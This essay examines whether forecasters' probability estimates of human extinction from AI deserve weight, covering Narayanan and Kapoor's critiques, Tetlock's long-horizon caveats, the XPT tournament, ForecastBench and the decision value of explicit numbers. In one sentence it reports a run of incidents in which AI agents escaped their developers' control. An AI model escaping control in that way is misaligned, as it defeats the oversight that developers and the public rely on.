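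Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from open models. Officials would have to explain to them why a speculative future risk justifies that burden, and they would need to get the explanation from the forecaster. If officials can cite only the forecaster's good record, those affected have no reasoning to examine.

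This objection would apply even to a forecaster who happened to be right, so no tournament result can answer it. It is strongest when a forecaster offers only a track record. Citizens can inspect Carlsmith's premises and reject one of them, but a forecaster's ranking gives them no reasoning to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction. They want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the XPT for its openness, but they think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply average many researchers' numbers.

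They restated the argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that policies that restrict freedom, such as requiring a licence to develop certain models, need a stronger justification than policies that don't, such as spending more on defences against AI risks. They also point to the fight over California's AI safety bill in 2024. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but many others, in their experience, thought the government was overstepping its authority and justifying it with reasons that didn't convince anyone who doubted the bill's premises.

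Read strictly, Narayanan and Kapoor's principle would block many contested laws, such as those on climate or public health, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people can debate how much justification should count. The principle works better as a requirement to publish the reasons for a law than as grounds for blocking it.

In the 2025 essay they also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. They see the risk of nuclear war as different because it depends on choices nobody has made yet, and more observation is unlikely to resolve it.

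The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of treating speculative risks as a separate category and giving them low priority. The asteroid YR4 gives that reply some support. It was a speculative risk in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, yet its 2 percent probability was about as well grounded as a probability can be. So calling a risk speculative is different from calling its probability baseless, and neither criticism is enough to show that the risk deserves little attention.

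A reader of the 2024 essay raised a further problem. Officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk. Analysts can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them, and they have a reasonably clear picture of how climate change would unfold without special measures. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A single figure for extinction therefore combines the danger with a guess about how people will respond. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts in general, and recommend asking how an outcome would change under different policies.

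People also interpret probability estimates differently and can change their meaning when repeating them. In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15 percent chance of doom as a techno-optimist's view. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. Shendruk complains that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific. Her own article quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

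### Whether the estimates run too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief may reasonably lead them to fear it too. They write that naming a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. Forecasting communities overlap with effective altruism, so people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Election forecasters would discover a shared bias after a few elections, but people forecasting extinction have no comparable results to correct theirs.

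Samotsvety's numbers fit this account, since the members with weaker ties to effective altruism gave a lower estimate than the group as a whole. But that comparison rests on only five people, and the account includes no estimate of how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive and don't discuss them, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for choosing policies, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high.

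Narayanan and Kapoor also give a technical reason. The log score can penalize an underestimate of a rare event severely but barely penalizes an overestimate, so they infer that a forecaster who is unsure should report the high end of the range.

The critics' own footnote supports a weaker conclusion, that the scoring rule rewards reporting the average of a forecaster's range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent. The average is 0.37 percent, well above the middle value but far below the top. Whether that counts as inflation depends on how the estimate is used. For someone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake, the average is the right figure.

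### Two places where the argument strains

After arguing that no forecasting record carries over to AI extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if any estimates deserve weight, they should be the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. Their reason is that past research found subject experts to be worse forecasters than people trained to combine information and avoid bias. They add that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. But their preference for these lower figures still relies on research into the same kind of question whose relevance to AI extinction they have just denied.

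Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Predicting progress isn't the same as predicting extinction, but this comparison does test forecasts about AI against outcomes.

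The other difficulty with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is their policy advice. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident about which policies would raise it. They want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

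In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Early warning systems and whistleblower protections meet that standard. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend that governments promote competition and open model releases, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Promoting competition and open releases is safe only if the risk from superintelligence is small. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change policy if AI develops differently from what the two of them expect.

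Later in 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan advised institutions to prepare to react quickly to unforeseeable effects and not to rely on "the false comfort of prediction". Their own position also includes predictions, some of which have been wrong. After a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

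### Whether such probabilities mean anything at all

Some critics go further and object in principle to putting probabilities on events like AI extinction. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, for instance, doubt that a probability means anything for many one-off events. If that is true of AI extinction, a better forecasting record could not help, because there would be no correct probability to estimate.

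Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander's defense of putting probabilities on unique events. Their own argument, which they describe as empirical, is that AI-extinction forecasts are extremely unreliable and lack justification at present. They accept that this could change in theory, though they don't expect it to. Good results in a large test on rare events, or evidence that forecasting skill carries over to new subjects, would therefore weaken their case, but neither would matter to someone who thinks such probabilities are meaningless.

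In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Vaden Masrani makes another argument from principle, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this argument, nobody can predict the future course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by rational methods what people will know in the future. Anyone who could would know it already. AI extinction looks like a clear case, since it depends on what researchers discover about building and controlling AI.

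Masrani anticipates the reply that scientists predict the climate decades ahead. He answers that climate predictions rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas predictions about AI rest on trends, such as the falling price of computing power. Trends eventually stop, just as a child who grows a foot in each of the first two years of life does not keep growing at that rate.

Max Daniel, a researcher whose objections Masrani quotes, thinks this argument proves too much, because social and economic development are also unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that governments shouldn't plan for them. Daniel thinks the difference between predicting climate change and predicting AI is a difference in difficulty, and that people cannot avoid quantifying their uncertainty.

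Popper's argument also concerns knowledge rather than subjective probability. It rules out knowing in advance what researchers will discover. Someone who gives AI extinction a 5 percent chance doesn't claim to know that, and the 5 percent partly reflects their uncertainty about it. The argument does count against anyone who treats a trend in computing power as a law and uses it to predict a date for superintelligence, and equally against anyone who is sure that the trend will stop in time.

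## What Tetlock and his collaborators say about long horizons

Tetlock was once at least as pessimistic about long-range forecasting as the critics. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he said there was "no evidence" that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out, apart from lucky hits and the "excruciatingly obvious", such as that there will be conflicts. He attributed this to butterfly effects, in which tiny events grow until they change the course of history. He added that in his first project, experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The best-known book on superforecasting therefore gives no support to estimates of AI risk for 2070 or 2100.

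The passage, which Open Philanthropy quotes in its review of long-range forecasting, combines a report on the evidence with a theory. It reports a lack of evidence in research up to 2015, which a few good studies could change. The theory is that butterfly effects set the limit, and if they do, long-range forecasters would fail however well they trained. The remark about five years is the weakest part. Accuracy fell toward chance but did not reach it, and when Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller drop than he had assumed. The forecasts also came from the experts in *Expert Political Judgment*, who made them long before anyone had identified superforecasters.

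### What he told effective altruists

In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, held at a 2019 effective altruism conference, Labenz asked how anyone could develop good judgment about very rare or very distant events, such as the world's population in 300 years. Tetlock had just attended a meeting where specialists presented climate and population models that ran to 2100 and even 2300. He called these "way beyond anything we look at" and said his own longest political forecasts covered five to ten years. He left out his few questions with longer horizons, presumably because nobody could score them yet.

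Tetlock said long-range prediction can work for some things, given "a very strong science base". He mentioned climate and, to some degree, population, though he found the spread of population estimates surprisingly wide. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly make an exception for forecasts based on good theories, but they find no such theory for AI extinction. On Tetlock's account, progress in the science of AI would do more to justify a forecast for 2100 than any number of tournament wins.

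Tetlock also said in the talk that he wasn't sure superforecasting was "ready for prime-time applications", but he was answering a question about conditional forecasts, not the distant future. Labenz had asked whether to let such forecasts from superforecasters guide his actions, giving the example of how likely a war with Iran would be if Donald Trump won the next election and how likely if someone else did. Tetlock replied that using forecasts this way was possible in principle but would take a dedicated group of good forecasters with diverse politics, which didn't exist.

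His doubt was about conditional questions and the people available to answer them. It is still relevant to AI policy, because how a law would affect the risk is a conditional question. Alexander reported in November 2026 that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they too had trouble with conditional questions, doing significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

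### The correction of 2024

By 2022 Tetlock's 25-year forecasts had come due, and he and his colleagues published the results in 2024. They also corrected a misreading of *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock himself had encouraged with a statement in 2015. The project found that accuracy fell for events further in the future, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the kind of event. But they write that it didn't show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy".

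The two statements are strictly compatible, since evidence that people can forecast ten years ahead could be missing because hardly anyone has checked. Few people expected to find skill 25 years out, so the early project asked such questions only occasionally, of small groups who had about a minute for each country. In 2015 Tetlock attributed the lack of evidence to a limit on what anyone can foresee, but in 2024 he presents butterfly effects as the position of one side in an unresolved argument.

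After the correction, people who think long-range forecasting is impossible can no longer rely on a popular citation. The correction doesn't support relying on superforecasters' estimates for 2100 either, since a project with no data on long horizons can't show that skill lasts. The newly scored forecasts came from specialists and educated generalists, and the specialists did better on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on border changes.

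Tetlock and colleagues also picked subjects that gave forecasters a fair chance. They wanted subjects that change slowly, for reasons researchers partly understand, and they required that 5 to 25 percent of cases change over 25 years. Below that range, a forecaster could look good just by predicting no change. Human extinction from AI falls outside the range because it has never happened, so even a perfect result would not have tested forecasts of it.

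### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues call the two camps Radical Skepticism and Moderate Meliorism. Radical Skeptics think long-range political forecasting soon becomes pointless. In their view, societies are so sensitive to small disturbances, and people measure those disturbances so badly, that nobody can tell which ones will matter or whether history will return to its old course afterwards. They attribute any apparent long-range skill to luck. The Skeptics predicted no effect for every hypothesis in the 2024 study.

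Moderate Meliorists expect accuracy to fall with time too, but unevenly. They think some parts of the world are stable enough to predict decades ahead, and that people who know a subject well and do well on early forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly. They also expect better forecasters to reason better about how risk accumulates. For example, someone who puts the chance of nuclear war at 1 percent each year, independent of other years, should put it at 63 percent over the next century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but people who carry the yearly figure over unchanged say 1 percent. Meliorists concede that an unforeseen shock can ruin even the best forecaster's record, and that experts are prone to fads and self-promotion.

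Tetlock and his collaborators lean towards Meliorism, and they set out to test Meliorist hypotheses. But they don't claim to have settled the debate in its favor, and they warn against sweeping conclusions from "so wobbly an evidentiary base". They think more data of the same kind wouldn't resolve it, because each camp can explain away almost any result. They imagine a study in which experts beat everyone on every topic at every horizon. Skeptics could call it a fluke or raise the standard for what counts as long-range skill. If the experts instead failed everywhere, Meliorists could blame the choice of topics, weak incentives or untalented forecasters. Neither camp has said in advance what result would change its mind.

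Their remedy is adversarial collaboration, a method from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which opponents design a study together, to which Tetlock and colleagues add a bet. Suppose Skeptics see a 10 percent chance that experts will have a sizeable lead on forecasts more than 25 years out, and Meliorists see a 50 percent chance. An undecided reader should become 83 percent confident in the Meliorists if the lead appears (0.5 ÷ 0.6) and 36 percent confident if it doesn't (0.5 ÷ 1.4). Outside reviewers would then mark down anyone who lost the bet and refused to change their view without offering a testable reason.

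The proposal would make for more honest debate, but a bet on horizons of more than 25 years still takes more than 25 years to settle, unless researchers find more old forecasts to score.

Critics of AI-risk estimates don't have to be Radical Skeptics. Masrani's argument from Popper comes close to that position, but Narayanan and Kapoor rest their case on the current lack of evidence. People who cite superforecasters on extinction need more than Moderate Meliorism, which holds only that some subjects are predictable at long range. They would still have to show that AI extinction is one of those subjects. Meliorists do have a good reply to anyone who dismisses a forecaster's record altogether. They say that giving the record zero weight implies certainty that some break with the past has made it completely uninformative. But a small positive weight is much less than most readers would take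 "strong track record" to mean.

### How one event would reverse the ranking

The nuclear weapons specialists who took part in 1997 gave a nuclear attack within ten years an average probability of 5 percent, while the other participants gave it 13 percent. No attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores for a hypothetical history in which a nuclear war occurred before 2007. In that case the specialists scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

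They warn more generally that the top forecasters will lose their ranking after a "bolt-from-the-blue" event whenever informed opinion took the danger less seriously than the public did. They call this a logical truth, because any scoring rule worth using gives the lower probability a worse score when the event happens. Similarly, the superforecasters in the XPT gave lower odds of human extinction from AI than the subject experts did, so they will look like the better forecasters in every year in which humanity survives.

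The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence for them, though. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 percent or a billion times smaller. At 5 percent a year, the world would have had a 28 percent chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war, compared with 98 percent at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. The absence of war therefore favours the lower figure by only about three and a half to one, and a reader with other grounds for worry could reasonably still believe the higher one.

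Most tournaments reward people for judging routine events, whose outcomes cluster around an average. With wars and other disasters, a few extreme cases can dwarf all the others. The authors also raise the possibility, as a question for later research, that forecasters who adapted to routine events may be more likely than others to miss a catastrophe. If so, a top ranking would be a slight reason to doubt someone's low estimate of the chance of a disaster.

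### Whether his own projects contradict the caveats

Tetlock helped to found the Forecasting Research Institute and co-wrote the account of the XPT, which collected forecasts out to 2100. This is consistent with the caveats above, which don't rule out attempting such forecasts. The concern is that nobody has shown them to be accurate, and a research programme is a reasonable response to that.

Tetlock's own co-authored work mostly fits this reading. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They propose adding reciprocal scoring to ordinary accuracy scores. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg, Tetlock and colleagues (2024) tested a way of getting experts to produce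 nearer-term questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. A Lawfare writer took much the same view from the 2022 paper, that long-range forecasting may turn out to be impossible but trying to improve it is still worthwhile.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that recording forecasts also lets people track how beliefs about these risks change over time. This record is useful even if the beliefs are wrong.

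The institute has sometimes aimed higher than that. According to the summary of *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the first report on the XPT, the tournament was meant to produce "high-quality forecasts" of risks over the next century. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100 as Tetlock taught people to, by comparing it with what happened. A few lines away, the same summary carefully describes superforecasters as accurate "on short-run questions". Readers who find the figures elsewhere may see neither that caveat nor the stated aim. In his column, for instance, Harford used Tetlock's name as a credential for AIRO's forecasts, although Tetlock's tournaments never scored forecasts of that kind.

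Tetlock has not withdrawn the caveats since 2024. He has tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk itself, and his *Vita* lists the resulting 2025 paper under the subtitle "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". At a conference in June 2026, reported in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), he said that people "often have very limited predictive ability" and then become very confident in explanations they come up with afterwards. He also complained that experts hide behind phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. So he still wants explicit numbers, though he doubts how far ahead people can predict. His newest point was that it felt strange to keep improving human judgment when AI might soon match or beat the best humans at it.

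### Good Judgment's objection to AI forecasters

The best evidence for that last remark comes from ForecastBench, the test of AI forecasters that Karger leads and Tetlock advises. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, spent much of 2026 disputing what the test shows. Its main argument applies the critics' reasoning about AI risk to AI forecasters.

ForecastBench asks questions with horizons from a week to ten years. Half of a system's score comes from data series such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures, and the other half from questions on public forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published in February, pointed out that the questions resolved so far leaned towards "short-horizon, data-rich topics", while longer-range questions that need more judgment were still pending. Superforecasters were then well ahead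 on the questions from forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that by April their Brier score on these questions was about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI.

That lead disappeared within months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from forecasting sites.

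Good Judgment objected that the human scores dated from 2024, when superforecasters had answered different questions, largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. The institute had itself warned that its comparison "grows less reliable over time", and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that even some questions from forecasting sites were really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Warren Hatch, writing for Good Judgment in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, argued that the hard cases are in geopolitics, policy and emerging technology, where data are sparse. Nobody had run a direct contest in those areas, so any claim about who had won was a guess.

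Newer results have weakened the part of this argument that says humans forecast better than AI. In July Good Judgment cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had been beating AI systems "by a large margin". That margin was about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it had fallen to 0.26 by the summer of 2026, far too small to distinguish from luck. The point about scope still holds, because Metaculus's contests also use short-term questions. Forecasting next month's events as well as the best humans does not show that an AI can forecast 2050.

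The same is true of human forecasters. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's example of superforecasters outdoing both the market and an AI is the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, which are short-range and rich in data. Good Judgment also supplied Open Philanthropy with superforecasters' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2070. If a machine's good scores on interest rates and temperatures don't show that it can forecast next year's geopolitics, then superforecasters' success at forecasting geopolitics a year ahead doesn't establish that they can forecast AI extinction.

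## The case for explicit probabilities as the best available option

Governments, companies and donors have to decide how much to spend on preventing human extinction from AI, even if no forecaster's record covers it. People who defend explicit probabilities say that anyone making such a decision already relies on a rough probability, and that it is better to write it down where others can check it.

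### The probability behind a decision

"All decisions encode predictions", according to *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. A donor who funds a safety project thinks it has a reasonable chance of working, and one who turns it down usually thinks the chance is too small. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told 80,000 Hours that participants in congressional hearings on AI likewise assume the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big they think it is.

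A short calculation gives the range of probabilities that a decision implies. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by an amount r. On average it saves r × L, so it is worth taking only if r is more than C/L. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a $1 billion programme breaks even when it lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points. If officials expect the programme to remove a tenth of the risk, it is worth the money only if the risk is above 0.1 percent.

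Now suppose the same officials reject a $100 billion programme that would also remove a tenth of the risk. That programme breaks even if the risk is 10 percent. If the officials are weighing only costs and benefits, their two decisions are consistent only if they put the risk between 0.1 and 10 percent, even if nobody mentioned a number.

| Cost of the programme | Fall in probability needed | Total risk needed, if it removes a tenth | Worth it at 0.3%? | Worth it at 3%? |
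|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01 points | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | 0.1 points | 1% | No | Yes |
| $100 billion | 1 point | 10% | No | No |

The 0.3 and 3 percent are roughly the probabilities that the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave for human extinction from AI by 2100. Karger advises people who use these forecasts to try both and see whether their decision changes. In the table it changes only for the $10 billion programme, so officials could settle the other two without deciding which group to believe. In practice the choice of forecast often matters. The researcher Matt Clancy's estimates of the returns to science differed a great deal depending on which group's forecasts he used.

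The calculation stops being useful when the loss has no limit. Some people count every future life that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss so large that the calculation justifies almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God.

Their practical answer is to choose policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, and they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. In the calculation, a policy whose other benefits match or outweigh its drawbacks has a C of zero or less, so it is justified at any probability.

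That works for measures such as better cyberdefence. It doesn't settle the disputed cases, where a policy has real downsides and people disagree about whether the danger justifies them. Narayanan and Kapoor take a position on those too, saying that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A product manager at Metaculus, replying in a personal capacity, asked "by how much?" and which range of risk estimates their preferred policies suit. Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that their view of AI misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can build resilience. Both are judgments about the future, and numbers would make them easier to compare with other people's.

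Still, the probability implied by a decision is evidence only of what the decision-maker assumes. A homeowner who refuses to buy fire insurance is acting as if a fire is unlikely, but that is no reason to think the house is safe.

### What vague words hide

President Obama asked advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60 percent. Both could truthfully have said "probably", but because they gave numbers, Obama noticed the gap and asked about it. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser tell the story in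 *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), citing Morell's account.

Scott Alexander makes the same point about trips to Mars in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). An expert might call a landing by 2050 "unlikely" whether the chance was 5 percent or 25 percent, yet a space agency might plan quite differently for each. Adding phrases such as "very unlikely" helps only if everyone agrees what they mean. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger for 80,000 Hours, said that when someone calls AI risk "high", she can't tell whether they mean 2 percent, 40 percent or 80 percent.

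Karger argues that policy debate needs a reference set of probabilities, even if they are all wrong. People can then say that they are much more or much less worried than the experts in a report, and explain what they think the experts missed. He compares such a reference set to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' expectations of the US economy since the 1960s. Comparing forecasts only works if everyone is forecasting the same event. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions for the XPT, and the definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe runs to three pages.

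People who state explicit probabilities can also discover where they agree. In a later study by the institute, one group put the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave 40 and 30 percent respectively. Part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing.

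Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too, as Lina Khan's optimistic estimate of 15 percent suggests. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They prefer plain words, and call the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, which gives no probability, "admirably blunt", although they disagree with it. But they also complained that Khan's figure was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which would be hard to say without a number.

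Their warning about anchoring is a better objection to Karger's reference set. When forecasters have little evidence, they may start from the XPT's published medians and adjust them slightly. Later estimates would then move closer together without anyone having learned anything. People who forecast extinction also don't find out regularly how wrong they were, as economists who forecast inflation do. Published figures can help people locate their disagreements, but growing agreement around those figures would be weak evidence that the figures are right.

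### Accountability over time

People with reputations to protect have good reason to avoid numbers. At the June 2026 conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School, Tetlock said of high-status forecasters that "the best they can do is tie". They may lose standing if a forecast turns out badly, but they don't gain any if it turns out well.

The Metaculus product manager gave Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of what explicit forecasts add. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question asking whether Russia would invade. Four days later, when 100 people had answered, their combined forecast was 34 percent. It was 45 percent on 28 January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". By 11 February it was 70 percent, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone can score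 the Metaculus forecasts against that outcome, but Biden's phrase would have been defensible whether or not Russia invaded.

It is a single example, picked after the event by an employee of the company that produced the forecast. Superforecasters had thought the invasion unlikely, but people know about that mistake only because the superforecasters had also given a number.

Readers can also check numbers for consistency before anything has happened. The Metaculus employee imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction figure to one in a thousand. These three numbers can't all be right, because a 1 percent chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already gives a one-in-100,000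 chance of extinction, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the employee had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and founded it with Tetlock and others, relies heavily on accountability to defend its work. He was answering *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a post by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. According to the post, effective altruists have spent close to $100 million on forecasting and can't point to decisions it has demonstrably improved. The post compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose fans look for problems to solve with it.

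In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, Rosenberg (2026) calls forecasting research one of the best tools for getting "specific and accountable beliefs" about AI. He gives the example that some researchers think leading economists are badly wrong about how AI will affect the economy over the next few years, while others think the economists are about right. Governments may spend billions depending on the answer. If someone records what each group expects now, officials will later be able to see which group to trust.

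Rosenberg is less convincing on results. He says that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and has reached senior US security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In his one public example, XPT participants expected AI models to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund better ones. A commenter objected that saying a forecast informed a decision doesn't show that the decision improved. Rosenberg himself says he is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact.

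He is also open about the scores, which have held forecasters accountable and have so far counted against superforecasters. He has been "underwhelmed" by how well experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities, because both often underestimate progress, and he said in his reply that the institute was still working out who the best AI forecasters are.

Explicit probabilities can be checked only on questions that resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones. Karger is just as cautious about using short-term questions to settle the long-term dispute, and says it is "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

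### Probabilities for events that happen once

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black, anyone can check that the probability of drawing white is 40 percent by drawing many times. Nobody can rerun an election or a century, so some people conclude that a probability for such an event means nothing.

Alexander answers with an example in which the forecasting team Samotsvety gives a 17 percent chance that Congress will impeach President Biden. When the team gives events a 17 percent chance, they happen about 17 percent of the time. Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and it would rise or fall sensibly with the news. An oil company that relied on such figures would do better over the years than one that picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason to refuse to call this number a probability, and says that anyone who objects can call it a "shmrobability" and use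 it in exactly the same way.

Tetlock's tournaments support using probabilities for one-time events. Forecasters did far better than chance on questions about events that could happen only once, such as Assad losing power, or that had never happened, such as a country leaving the euro. Calibration is measured across a whole set of forecasts, so the events don't need to be repeats of one another. Alexander adds that, in studies, events to which superforecasters assign a 23 percent chance happen closer to 23 percent of the time than 20 percent.

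Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this, but they disagree with Alexander when he extends the argument to AI. He gives a 20 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2100 and says people should treat that figure like any other probability estimate. But it has few of the properties that made the 17 percent useful. There is no scored set of similar forecasts to show that it is calibrated. Good forecasters disagree widely about it, as the spread of answers even within Samotsvety showed. And nobody can use it repeatedly to see whether doing so gives good results.

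Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. That seems right. He is less persuasive when he says that someone with no knowledge should answer 50 percent. If the question offers three outcomes, in which AI destroys humanity, transforms life without destroying it, or changes little, someone equally ignorant would give each a one-third chance. His main point is that people do know something, for example that most technologies haven't ended the world. But when evidence is thin, the wording of the question can greatly affect the answer.

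### How much weight a record deserves

If the Moderate Meliorists are right that a good record is worth something, someone still has to decide how much. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Alexander describes trying to decide this for himself. He had put the risk of AI extinction at 33 percent, and the XPT's superforecasters had put it at 0.38 percent. He wishes people who distrust vaccines would defer to experts, so he felt it would be hypocritical to ignore the experts himself.

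On the other hand, Alexander had read an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. McCluskey reported that many of the others dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and that one participant thought it a mystery how an AI could understand causality. These arguments didn't impress Alexander. In the end he lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent.

Alexander wasn't following a formula, so the weight he gave the superforecasters depends on how one combines the numbers. Averaging probabilities implies a weight between 25 and 40 percent, while a weighted geometric mean of the odds, the method Lifland used with equal weights for Samotsvety, implies only 8 to 14 percent. No tournament has shown which weight is right for a question like this one.

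Even a very small weight on the superforecasters' forecast can change some readers' estimates a lot and others' hardly at all. Suppose two readers average probabilities and give the superforecasters a weight of 1 percent. A reader who started at 33 percent would end at 32.7 percent. A reader who started at one in a million would end at about 39 in a million, almost forty times as high. If they used a geometric mean of odds instead, the second reader's estimate would rise by less than a tenth. So the rule that a record should count for something leaves open the important choice of how to combine the estimates.

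Karger told 80,000 Hours that there are reasonable arguments for relying on either group. Superforecasters have the better-tested record, but experts may know more when a technology is changing quickly. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. Very little research has examined how well people forecast very unlikely events, and if they tend to overestimate the probabilities, both groups' estimates could be too high. People also chose whether to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the dangers weren't real, which may have pushed the superforecasters' figure up, while some of the most worried experts may have stayed out because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks.

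In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an election forecaster predicts an alien landing, and they say the forecast wouldn't change their minds at all. Taken literally, this gives the forecaster's track record zero weight, which is too little. But their objection still holds if the weight is tiny, because an official may as well ignore a track record that gets too little weight to change any decision.

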